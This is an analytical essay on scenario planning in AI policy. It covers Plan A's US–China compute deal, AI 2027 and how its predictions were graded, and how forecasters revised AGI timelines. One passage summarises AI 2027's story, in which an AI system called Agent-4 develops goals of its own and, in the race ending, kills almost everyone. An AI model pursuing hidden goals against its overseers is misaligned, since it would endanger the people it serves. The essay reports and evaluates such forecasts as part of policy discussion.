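Considering a second scenario can weaken the effect of the first. In three experiments published in 1995, the psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event and then judge what was likely to happen. People who had explained only one outcome tended to favour it. Explaining a second reduced this bias, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, but only if people found it plausible. Adding an optimistic scenario that nobody believes therefore probably won't balance a gripping pessimistic one.

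Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found something similar among people who plan American freight transport. In field experiments published in 2015, these specialists judged possible long-term investments before and after working with scenarios. After a single scenario, they tended to view an investment more favourably if it would be useful in that future and less favourably if it would not. After several scenarios, they leaned towards more flexible investments. Wack's method should have this effect, without anyone having to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

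The benefit of detailed scenarios may even depend on a bias. The management scholar Paul Schoemaker argued in 1993 that scenarios use one error to correct another. People are too confident in the future they expect, and a detailed story makes a neglected possibility seem more likely than it is. The two errors can partly cancel out, but they may differ in size. Tetlock's foxes overcorrected because they had less overconfidence to begin with.

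Training in probability seems to improve forecasts more than training in scenarios does. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to a short course on scenarios, a short course on probability or no course. Both courses improved accuracy in the first year, but the one on probability helped somewhat more. A planner can use both methods by thinking of possibilities with scenarios and then dividing 100% among them, with a share for "none of these".

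### Better decisions and satisfied participants

Shell's success is the most famous evidence for scenario planning, but we can't know how the company would have done without Wack. It might have coped with the oil crisis for other reasons, and firms that wrote equally good scenarios but went bankrupt seldom publish articles about the experience. Clare Harries, who reviewed the question in 2003, asked what counts as a good decision. It could be one that planners reached through consistent reasoning, or one that turned out well. Because a sensible decision can turn out badly, a single company's results can't settle whether scenario planning improves decisions.

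Much of the later research, including a series of studies by Thomas Chermack and colleagues, relies on questionnaires that participants complete before and after a workshop. Participants may report that they learned a lot or talked more openly with colleagues. That could be valuable, but people who have given up two days for an exercise have a reason to think it was worthwhile. Feeling well prepared is also a bad sign if it comes from overconfidence. An experiment that Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 comes closer to measuring decisions. Students who completed a full scenario exercise were less easily swayed by the wording of a problem.

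Evidence from companies' results is suggestive but weak. René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum compared how well companies' methods for anticipating change matched their needs in 2008 with the companies' results in 2015. The well-matched companies were 33% more profitable than average. But a well-run company is likely to have both good foresight and good profits, and foresight includes much more than scenarios. Two earlier studies of British water companies and IT consultancies gave mixed results.

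It is fairly clear that scenarios change what people consider and prefer, and that using several does this in a healthier way than using one. The evidence on whether organisations that use scenarios make better decisions is still mostly testimony.

### Writing out how a plan would succeed

Planners can also use detail to test a policy they already favour. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls this method scenario scrutiny. The planner tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, and finds out what gets in the way. The scenario specifies who does what and when, working forward from the present, with every other government, company and AI system responding in its own interest. Whenever the scenario depends on luck or on someone acting out of character, the planner has to change the policy or admit the weakness.

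This can lead to the overconfidence in plans that Tversky and Kahneman warned about if the writer's aim is to finish the story. Whether it does depends on how the writer treats the other actors. In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's post, one reader doubted that governments act rationally enough for anyone to predict them from their interests. The reply was that a plan is weaker, though not hopeless, if it works only when a major actor behaves "significantly contrary to its incentives". The writer can still defend such a step, but has to give a reason.

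Difficulty in writing the story is ambiguous evidence about the plan. A policy analyst who can't write a convincing scene in Beijing may just not know much about Chinese politics, while a talented novelist could make a hopeless plan read smoothly. Scrutinizing a scenario is most useful when it produces a specific objection that other people can check, such as "nobody has a reason to report this".

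Another limitation is that a scenario's author usually wants the plan to succeed. The psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem" addresses this by having a team suppose that its plan has already failed and write down why. In a war game, other people play the opponents and try to win. Either method works well alongside scenario scrutiny because it doesn't leave the author to imagine what could defeat the plan.

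### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project argues on its website that most AI policy proposals fail under scenario scrutiny, and that few people try it because they might find problems in their own ideas. In July 2026 it applied the method to its own plan in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan aims for superintelligence to arrive over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

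*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments enforce the agreement by controlling new chips at the factory. They also trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of the chips. It calculates that secretly training a dangerous system on the remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade.

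AI companies also have to publish their research, including how they train their models, but they keep the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private. Companies around the world catch up with the leaders. In the early 2030s the two governments let AI improve in step, up to the level of the best human experts. They hold it there for several years while huge numbers of these systems work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident that AIs will act as intended, they give AIs some powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

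The AI Futures Project compares this with four other courses the United States might take. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises them roughly as follows.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down together |
| B | Sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | Slows down only as far as its lead allows |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
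| S | Shuts development down |

Plan S is the closest rival to Plan A. According to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, people should prefer Plan S if they think a deal would be stable and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety. They should prefer Plan A if they think a deal would eventually collapse and more capable AI would be both safe and helpful in the meantime. Readers who disagree with either judgement can still see what would change the recommendation. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

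### Recommendation and prediction

The AI Futures Project presents the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and what happens afterwards as a prediction. Pointing out that governments probably won't adopt the plan is therefore not enough to refute the story.

In the story itself, it is hard to tell what is assumed from what is predicted. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that the United States "makes only good choices" while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when that serves its own interests. But Americans have to make good choices for more than ten years, through several elections and the loss of most jobs. Continued voter support for the deal seems like something to predict, but the premise assumes it. *A short summary of AI 2040* accepts this as fair in a positive vision, but points out that readers still need to know how to create the political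 will in the real world.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that if both presidential candidates in 2028 are competing to sound tough on unpopular AI companies, one of them might promise to nationalise the companies. The commenter added that the United States once banned alcohol outright, so a drastic step isn't unthinkable. None of the five plans covers this possibility. The commenter could see the omission because the story describes the election campaign, which a list of policy principles would have left out.

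Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped critique drafts, called the result "selective optimism", according to Mowshowitz. Readers can't easily tell which parts to aim for and which are there for realism. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, dislikes the whole genre. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his objections that it mixes description, prediction and values, and that so much detail can create "a false sense of coherence". He also thinks a story written in advance fixes too much, since governments mostly learn by trial and error.

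Kokotajlo and his colleagues replied that they wished they had separated predictions from recommendations better. They rejected the charge of false coherence, saying they often had to abandon an idea they liked because it contradicted another part of the story. Scenario scrutiny ought to expose such contradictions, and a list of the abandoned ideas would be good evidence that it does. But this doesn't fully answer Krier, because a consistent story can still rest on a wrong view of how fast companies adopt AI.

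The two sides seem to mean different things by trial and error. Krier wants governments to be free to change course, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues want ten extra years to make mistakes with AI before one is fatal. A government could want both, but it would then have to work out which parts of the deal it could renegotiate without losing the extra time.

### Too many unlikely steps

Plan A has admirers even among people who doubt it. Nate Soares called it the "best concrete vision of a positive future I've ever seen", though he doesn't expect it to work as written. Andy Masley, an early reviewer who takes no position on several of its assumptions, was surprised at how hard it was to find flaws in the reasoning that followed from them. Boaz Barak of OpenAI liked its emphasis on openness.

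Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to the plan was that "too many low probability things have to go right", a line Mowshowitz also quotes. The AI Futures Project largely agrees. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the plan's authors see a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. Together, these figures imply only a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

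Low odds would be a fatal objection to a forecast, but a plan can be worth recommending even if people are unlikely to follow it. A doctor can sensibly tell a patient to stop smoking while expecting the patient to carry on. Hobbhahn himself decided that he had been wrong to call the plan unrealistic because of its low odds, which might only show that the problem is hard. A recommendation should be judged by comparing the odds of a good outcome if people try the plan with the odds if they try something else. Since the attempt may well fail, the consequences of failure also matter a lot.

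Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, thinks it would fail gracefully, because inspections and openness would help even if governments carried out the rest of it badly. Tom Davidson fears the opposite. His essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the world would go on building chips during the deal. If the deal broke down in 2033, AI could then improve itself about 25 times faster than it would have without the delay. If it broke down in 2040, the figure would be about 600 times. A transition that would have taken a year would take two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

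Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if nobody attempts Plan A and 15% if the deal lasts. An attempt has a 30% chance of producing a lasting deal, a 30% chance of producing none, which leaves things as they were, and a 40% chance of producing a deal that collapses halfway. If x is the chance of catastrophe after a collapse, the overall chance is

0.3 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4x = 0.195 + 0.4x.

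The attempt is worth making if this is below 50%, which requires x to be below about 76%. If Greenblatt is right, x is probably well below that, but it could be higher if Davidson is right. Evidence that a collapsed deal is worse than no deal would weaken the case for Plan A more than a count of the unlikely things that have to happen.

### Who would enforce the deal

The AI Futures Project answers Davidson's worry with a plan to make sure the extra chips wouldn't survive if the deal collapsed. China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, each close to the other's armed forces. If the deal did collapse, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy the chips rather than lose them. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. The Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction",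 after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

Before Plan A came out, a reader of the AI Futures Project's post on scenario scrutiny complained that every scenario implicitly assumes someone has the authority to act. If nobody can legitimately pause, verify or enforce, the reader wrote, the story is just fiction. Plan A partly answers this objection, because mutual threats can deter cheating without a world government, but they are a very crude way to settle an ordinary disagreement.

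The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* uses an episode from the story to question its plan. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president phones Xi Jinping: "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. The reviewer asks what would have happened if Xi had refused, since the plan has no court, vote or other procedure to fall back on before the two countries start destroying each other's data centres.

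The reviewer adds that nuclear deterrence relies on fairly clear signals. Radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas the warning of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A government that couldn't trust the signal would worry that its rival might wreck the data centres for another reason, such as having an economy that depended on them less. It would then be reluctant to sign.

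A co-author of the plan at the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that anyone with a better procedure was welcome to propose it, and that even a deal without a better procedure would improve on the present. The last point is a reasonable defence of the plan's value but does little to explain why two suspicious governments would accept it. The co-author conceded that China might not need a deal if it caught up, but thought the United States would then want a deal more. The plan therefore has to appeal to whichever country is ahead, since that country has less reason to sign.

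This dispute is good evidence for writing plans as stories. "The two governments would agree on which research to ban" sounds harmless in a summary. The gap in the plan became obvious only when somebody had to write the telephone call. The writer then avoided the problem by having Xi agree, and only an outside reader objected.

### Eight per cent of Americans in work

In Plan A, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Today about half of all Americans do, counting children and pensioners. A "citizen's dividend" replaces wages, and Alexander reports that it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Kokotajlo predicts in an interview that people will feel "incredibly wealthy", and Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview also describes the social upheaval as "bewildering and scary".

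The 8% figure is part of a positive vision, but it is easy to read as bleak. "Freedom from having to work" would have described the same society and let readers picture a pleasant version of it, as utopian writers often do. The exact figure makes readers think about their own jobs and what their neighbours would do all day.

The figure also gives sceptics something to attack, though the plan doesn't need it. Krier doubts that robots would become reliable, legal and useful to businesses so quickly, or that the economy could grow so fast. Mowshowitz calls the economic forecasts the most open to criticism, but thinks the recommendations would survive much slower growth. Inspectors could still count chips if most people kept their jobs. Leaving the figure out would have made Plan A easier to accept, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect something like it, and a politician who signed the deal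 without knowing that could rightly feel misled.

### Five scenarios and no single path

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five detailed scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. The centre doesn't say which future is most likely or choose one to aim for. It intends policymakers to test their own ideas against all of them.

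In the "Plateau" scenario, a leading company makes one last attempt in 2027 to build a much better AI by using far more computing power. In one ending, the attempt fails. Share prices crash, but cheap, openly available models keep spreading, and people have time to adapt. In the other, it succeeds, and a rival publishes the weights of a similar system. By December, a group of researchers has removed the published system's safeguards, and hackers are using it to attack shops, delivery networks and town halls.

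A European minister who wants public services to use open models would welcome the first ending and be alarmed by the second. Banning the publication of powerful models would avoid the second, but in another scenario, "Big AI", restrictions on open models help a few companies take control of the market. Neither unrestricted publication nor a ban works well in all three scenarios. Better defences against hacking help in all of them, and the centre recommends building resilience alongside openness.

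Under this test, Plan A's ban on publishing the weights of the most advanced models looks like one of its weaker parts. The author who replied to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* said the plan would still work without the ban. A plan's author may find it hard to see which parts are optional while writing a story in which they all fit together. Testing the plan against futures that someone else imagined makes this easier.

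Sets of scenarios go out of date as well. In "Plateau", AI has largely stopped improving by late 2026 for lack of data and money. That didn't happen, so a planner can now give that scenario much less attention. Plan A's timetable can go out of date just as easily, but there a wrong date could disrupt the whole sequence.

The centre's general advice to governments is to hire more technical experts, make policy more quickly and improve their foresight, partly by combining scenarios with numerical forecasts. These measures would be useful in any of the ten endings. But they wouldn't settle whether a president in 2029 should sign a treaty with China, because a measure that suits every future tends to be too mild for the worst one. The invented scores below, out of 10, illustrate this difficulty.

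| Choice | AI stalls | AI improves steadily | AI takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Prepare inspectors and equipment | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Slow down by treaty now | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Planners can choose without probabilities by comparing how far each option could fall short of the best one available. Carrying on could fall short by 8 points if AI takes off, the treaty by 6 if AI stalls, and preparing inspectors by only 4, so preparing inspectors is the cautious choice. But it scores only 4 if AI takes off, which may not be good enough if a low score means extinction. If the other two futures are equally likely, anyone who puts the chance of a take-off above about 47% would get a higher average score from the treaty. The choice therefore still depends on probabilities, which planners often turn to scenarios to avoid.

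Mowshowitz quotes Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as saying he would side with Plan A's critics if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its supporters if he were sure superintelligence was coming in 2030. Buterin doesn't know which is true, so he favours work that is "clearly worth doing in both worlds", such as secure software and protection against pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees that this work is good but thinks it wouldn't be enough if superintelligence arrived.

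Buterin also proposes a compromise based on the early signs planners are supposed to watch for. People who disagree about AI would agree in advance on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%. If enough of these events happened by a certain date, everyone would become much more willing to slow down. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect the events to happen, and worried people could accept it because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the bargain, because people have already passed several supposed red lines in AI with little thought.

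## How dated predictions win and lose credibility

Buterin's bargain would require people to say in advance which events would change their minds, and by when. Forecasters who give dates and figures make a similar commitment. Almost nothing that happens in a single year could disprove a prediction that AI will transform the economy, but by January 2026 anyone could check whether the leading AI company was earning about $18 billion a year, as *AI 2027* had predicted. Someone with a long record of specific, correct predictions has earned more trust than someone who never risked being wrong. But critics can easily quote a missed date to dismiss an argument that didn't depend on it.

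Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has both won and lost credibility through dated predictions. One dated story made his reputation, and newspapers later reported that he had pushed back the date in his next one.

### The 2021 scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that described progress in AI year by year. As Kokotajlo and colleagues point out, he predicted that models would reason in writing before they answered, and that they would do better with more computing time. He also predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on exports of AI chips.

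Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't check the date could take Kokotajlo's post for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. OpenAI hired him about a year after he wrote it. He had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but it didn't appear while he worked there. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it.

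The post also contained both overestimates and underestimates. Kokotajlo greatly overestimated how far AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological territories. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy like an expert in 2025, but Meta already had a strong player, Cicero, in 2022.

Four good predictions could be luck, though if each had a 20% chance of coming true and they were independent, all four would come true only about once in 600 attempts (0.2^4 = 0.0016). Kokotajlo made many more than four, and admirers naturally list the successes. But very few people were publishing year-by-year accounts of AI in 2021, so readers can't have picked his out of hundreds that failed. The post is decent evidence that he understood where AI was heading. It is weaker evidence about the sequel, because the earlier post mostly extended existing trends, while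 *AI 2027* also predicts what happens once AI starts to improve itself.

### One story with two endings

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

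In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI systems, each of which speeds up work on the next. By March 2027 they write code better than any person, and by September a system called Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research. OpenBrain then finds signs that Agent-4 has goals of its own. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing its lead over China, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 and builds systems that people can understand better, and people stay in control.

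Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe their goal as "predictive accuracy" and say that neither ending is a recommendation. They wrote the race ending without aiming for any particular outcome, but they wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore harder to treat as a plain forecast.

Even the race ending contains many details that its authors considered unlikely. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they chose what seemed most probable on the big questions, such as when AI would arrive and whether it would be misaligned, and then had to fill in the rest. For instance, they gave the AI in their story one particular set of goals, though he recalls giving those goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Any other specific goals might have been even less likely.

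### The most likely year and the median

The year in the title, 2027, was the one its authors thought most likely for AGI's arrival, called the mode. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Many readers took the title to mean that the authors were confident AGI would arrive in 2027. The mode and median can differ by years when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as in this invented example.

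| When AGI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 18% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030, and there is a 76% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. Someone who held this view and put 2027 in a title would expect the title to look wrong.

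When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 and Kokotajlo's was 2028. Alexander said at the time that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 but moved back a year while they were writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four out of five possible futures.

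On 22 November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to its introduction explaining that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year and that their medians were later. Alexander's launch post shows that this wasn't a retreat, though a critic could call it one because the note came seven months late and after progress had turned out slower than in the story. But the authors chose a title that was easy to misunderstand, and far more people see a title than read a launch post.

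Choosing the most likely next step at each point in the story could also have made it too fast. Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. Each takes one year with a probability of 40%, two years with a probability of 35%, or three years with a probability of 25%. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will have both finished in two years, but the chance of that is only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The most likely total is four years, which can happen in three ways and has a chance of about 32%. Stories written this way therefore tend to predict events too early, though tabletop exercises and numerical models could have helped to correct this bias.

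### Storytelling as persuasion

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, thinks *AI 2027* relies on "the narrative techniques - not forecasting" for its force. His essay *The “AI 2027” Scenario* calls it masterful as a vivid thriller and notes that even Vice President Vance claimed to have read it. But when readers need to know how one of the new systems works, they learn what the president's advisers think of it instead. Marcus complains that each system from Agent-1 to Agent-5 is far better than the last, with no real account of how anyone built it.

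Marcus's criticism is partly unfair. Agent-3, for example, relies on "neuralese recurrence", in which a model passes its reasoning along as long lists of numbers instead of words. Marcus dismisses this as science fiction, but researchers at Meta had published a version of it in 2024. He is right, though, that an idea that has worked on a small scale may not work on a large one, and the story assumes that it does.

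Marcus also multiplies the probabilities of the story's steps. If eight independent things must happen, each with a 5% chance, the probability of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion. This is the multiple-stage fallacy that Arbital describes. The steps aren't independent, because an AI that greatly speeds up research makes later breakthroughs more likely. The result also depends almost entirely on the 5%, which Marcus offers as a generous guess. If each step had a 50% chance, given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole story would be 0.4%, and at 80% per step it would be 17%.

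He also treats delay and failure as almost the same thing. In one sentence a late step moves the timeline back, and in another a missing step makes the whole scenario fail. The difference matters to a reader deciding whether to worry, because the story's warning would still be right if the events happened three years late.

Marcus's own predictions have a mixed record. He thought there was only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. He was largely right, since AI by then helped greatly with programming but much less with the rest of research. He also thought such agents would probably remain buggy demonstrations for years, but by autumn 2026 they were considerably speeding up the leading companies' work.

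His last objection is that frightening stories backfire, because when superintelligence seems close, investors give AI companies more money and hawks in Washington and Beijing demand a faster race. He offers no evidence that *AI 2027* had this effect, though the effect is plausible. He also complains that *AI 2027* never considers working with China, which became the centre of the same team's next scenario, Plan A.

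Other readers liked the book-length detail without relying on it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended the scenario even though "nobody has a crystal ball", because such writing can help people notice important questions. On this view, the accuracy of the dates hardly matters. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues also wanted people to be able to see later who had been right, so they made concrete predictions and invited others to publish their disagreements.

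### A curve that reaches infinity

The most technical criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal, and concerned the numerical model behind the dates. That model relied partly on AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons had been doubling every few months. In one version of the forecast, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

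If the first doubling takes T months, the time needed for all the later ones as well is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. Today's abilities therefore have surprisingly little effect on the predicted date, though they ought to matter a great deal. Titotal also showed that several other curves fit the few available data points about as well and lead to very different dates.

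The forecasters thought later doublings might be easier, and therefore faster, because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. They also gave ordinary exponential growth a large share of the probability. But they conceded that a graph they had shared on social media did not match their model's typical output, and they apologised for it. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

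Lifland had never fully trusted the model. It predicted superhuman coding in December 2028, while his own median was 2030. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 was the better estimate. By November he expected AI to be replacing human researchers in 2027, which would make even December 2028 too late. A bad model can produce a good date by luck, so his change of view doesn't vindicate the equation.

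### Grading the story

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the *AI 2027* story with actual events. For each numerical prediction, the Project calculated how fast the world was moving relative to the story. For example, the leading company in the story reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion that April and reached $500 billion in October. The rise therefore took six months instead of about two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

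Overall, the numbers were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the story had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on time. Companies were using programming agents much more, while agents for ordinary errands were struggling to find users. But no American company led by more than two months, whereas OpenBrain leads by three to nine months in the story.

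The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the Project averaged within categories first. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The result also depends on which version of the graph that titotal criticised is used. Time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace in the original, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version. The Project published both comparisons.

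A grade can also fall because the starting point has changed. On the blog Second Thoughts, readers discussed a score of 17% for how much AI was speeding up research. One of the forecasters replied that the score was low mostly because they now thought AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had believed at the time. The speed-up had grown, but from a lower base. An independent check in autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was much more favorable and put the world only about a month behind the story. It mainly checked which events had happened, and events are easier to match than numbers.

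By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. It considered the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the story. The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, since the Chinese government had not merged its AI companies or made computing power an overriding priority. The leading American companies were also less secure against hackers than OpenBrain. The largest error was in how much the public would be thinking about AI, at least according to the survey the forecasters had chosen.

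Forecasters can grade the story this precisely only because it was so specific. They can also use the grades to adjust its later dates. If the world keeps moving at 75% of the story's speed, companies should fully automate coding in mid-2027 instead of March 2027. However, the graded part covers only the slow beginning. Nobody can yet grade what Agent-4 does, how the president responds or how the story ends, which are the parts that frighten people.

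### Moving the date

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median arrival dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have forecast for AGI over the years. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
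| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers covered the change when the predicted dates moved later. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc wrote that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. But in *AI 2027*, humanity survives until 2030 even in the worse ending. The Project also complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median, and had mistaken figures based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but the change looks like three and a half when measured from the year in the title.

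The newspapers were still right that both men now expected AGI later. The correction included a long table and several definitions, so it was unlikely to get as much attention as a headline.

The predicted dates soon moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because programming agents had improved faster than expected. They subtitled the post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August the forecast dates moved slightly earlier.

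The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather have it alone than the best human researchers without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

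Their main reason was a report by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was now responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. If 1 is the old speed, AI's contribution brings it to about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

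That is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under the forecasters' own model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%. The estimate is rough, though, because METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would range from almost nothing to a 2.5-fold speed-up.

The headline of *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, said that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his tune and that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive next year. But the article was more careful than the January ones, because it also reported that METR's 80% was a subjective guess and that the public version of the report left out the evidence that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed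 that the forecasts had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to a report that should not have surprised them.

Kokotajlo's median forecast went from 2027 to the end of 2030 within a year, and ten months later his team saw about an even chance by the end of 2027. Frequent revisions can be a sign of honesty, and they are better than ignoring new evidence, but swings this large suggest that readers should have paid less attention to any single date and more to the wide range around it.

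### *The Population Bomb*

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, opened with the claim that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. It sold about two million copies. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere did kill several million people in that decade, but not the hundreds of millions he had predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests faster than the population grew. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

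The book also contained three scenarios, which Ehrlich labelled possibilities, not predictions. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, called the scenarios its biggest tactical error, because critics kept citing them as failed forecasts. Citrini had the same problem. But Ehrlich's label did not apply to the book's opening sentence about the 1970s, which was a prediction.

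When a predicted date passes without the event, readers can discount the date, the author or the whole concern. The Ehrlichs mainly discounted the date. They said they had underestimated how resilient the world's food system was, but that the book had been too optimistic about the environment in general. Other scientists did not discount the author much, and in 1990 Ehrlich won the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest awards in ecology. In the same year he lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over a decade. Outside science his name became shorthand for false alarms, and people who doubt warnings about climate change still bring him up.

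Concern about population growth also faded, but Ehrlich's missed date was only one reason. Birth rates fell in most of the world, and India's forced sterilisations in the 1970s made population control look cruel, so no one can say how much his mistake contributed.

When a dated prediction fails, the reason it failed should determine which of its claims readers discount. Ehrlich's prediction failed because he was wrong about the mechanism: food production could outpace population for decades. That was a good reason to doubt the danger as well as the date. Progress on the measures forecast in *AI 2027* was at first slower than predicted but in the predicted direction, which is a reason to change the date. Its mistake about China should make readers trust its political predictions less.

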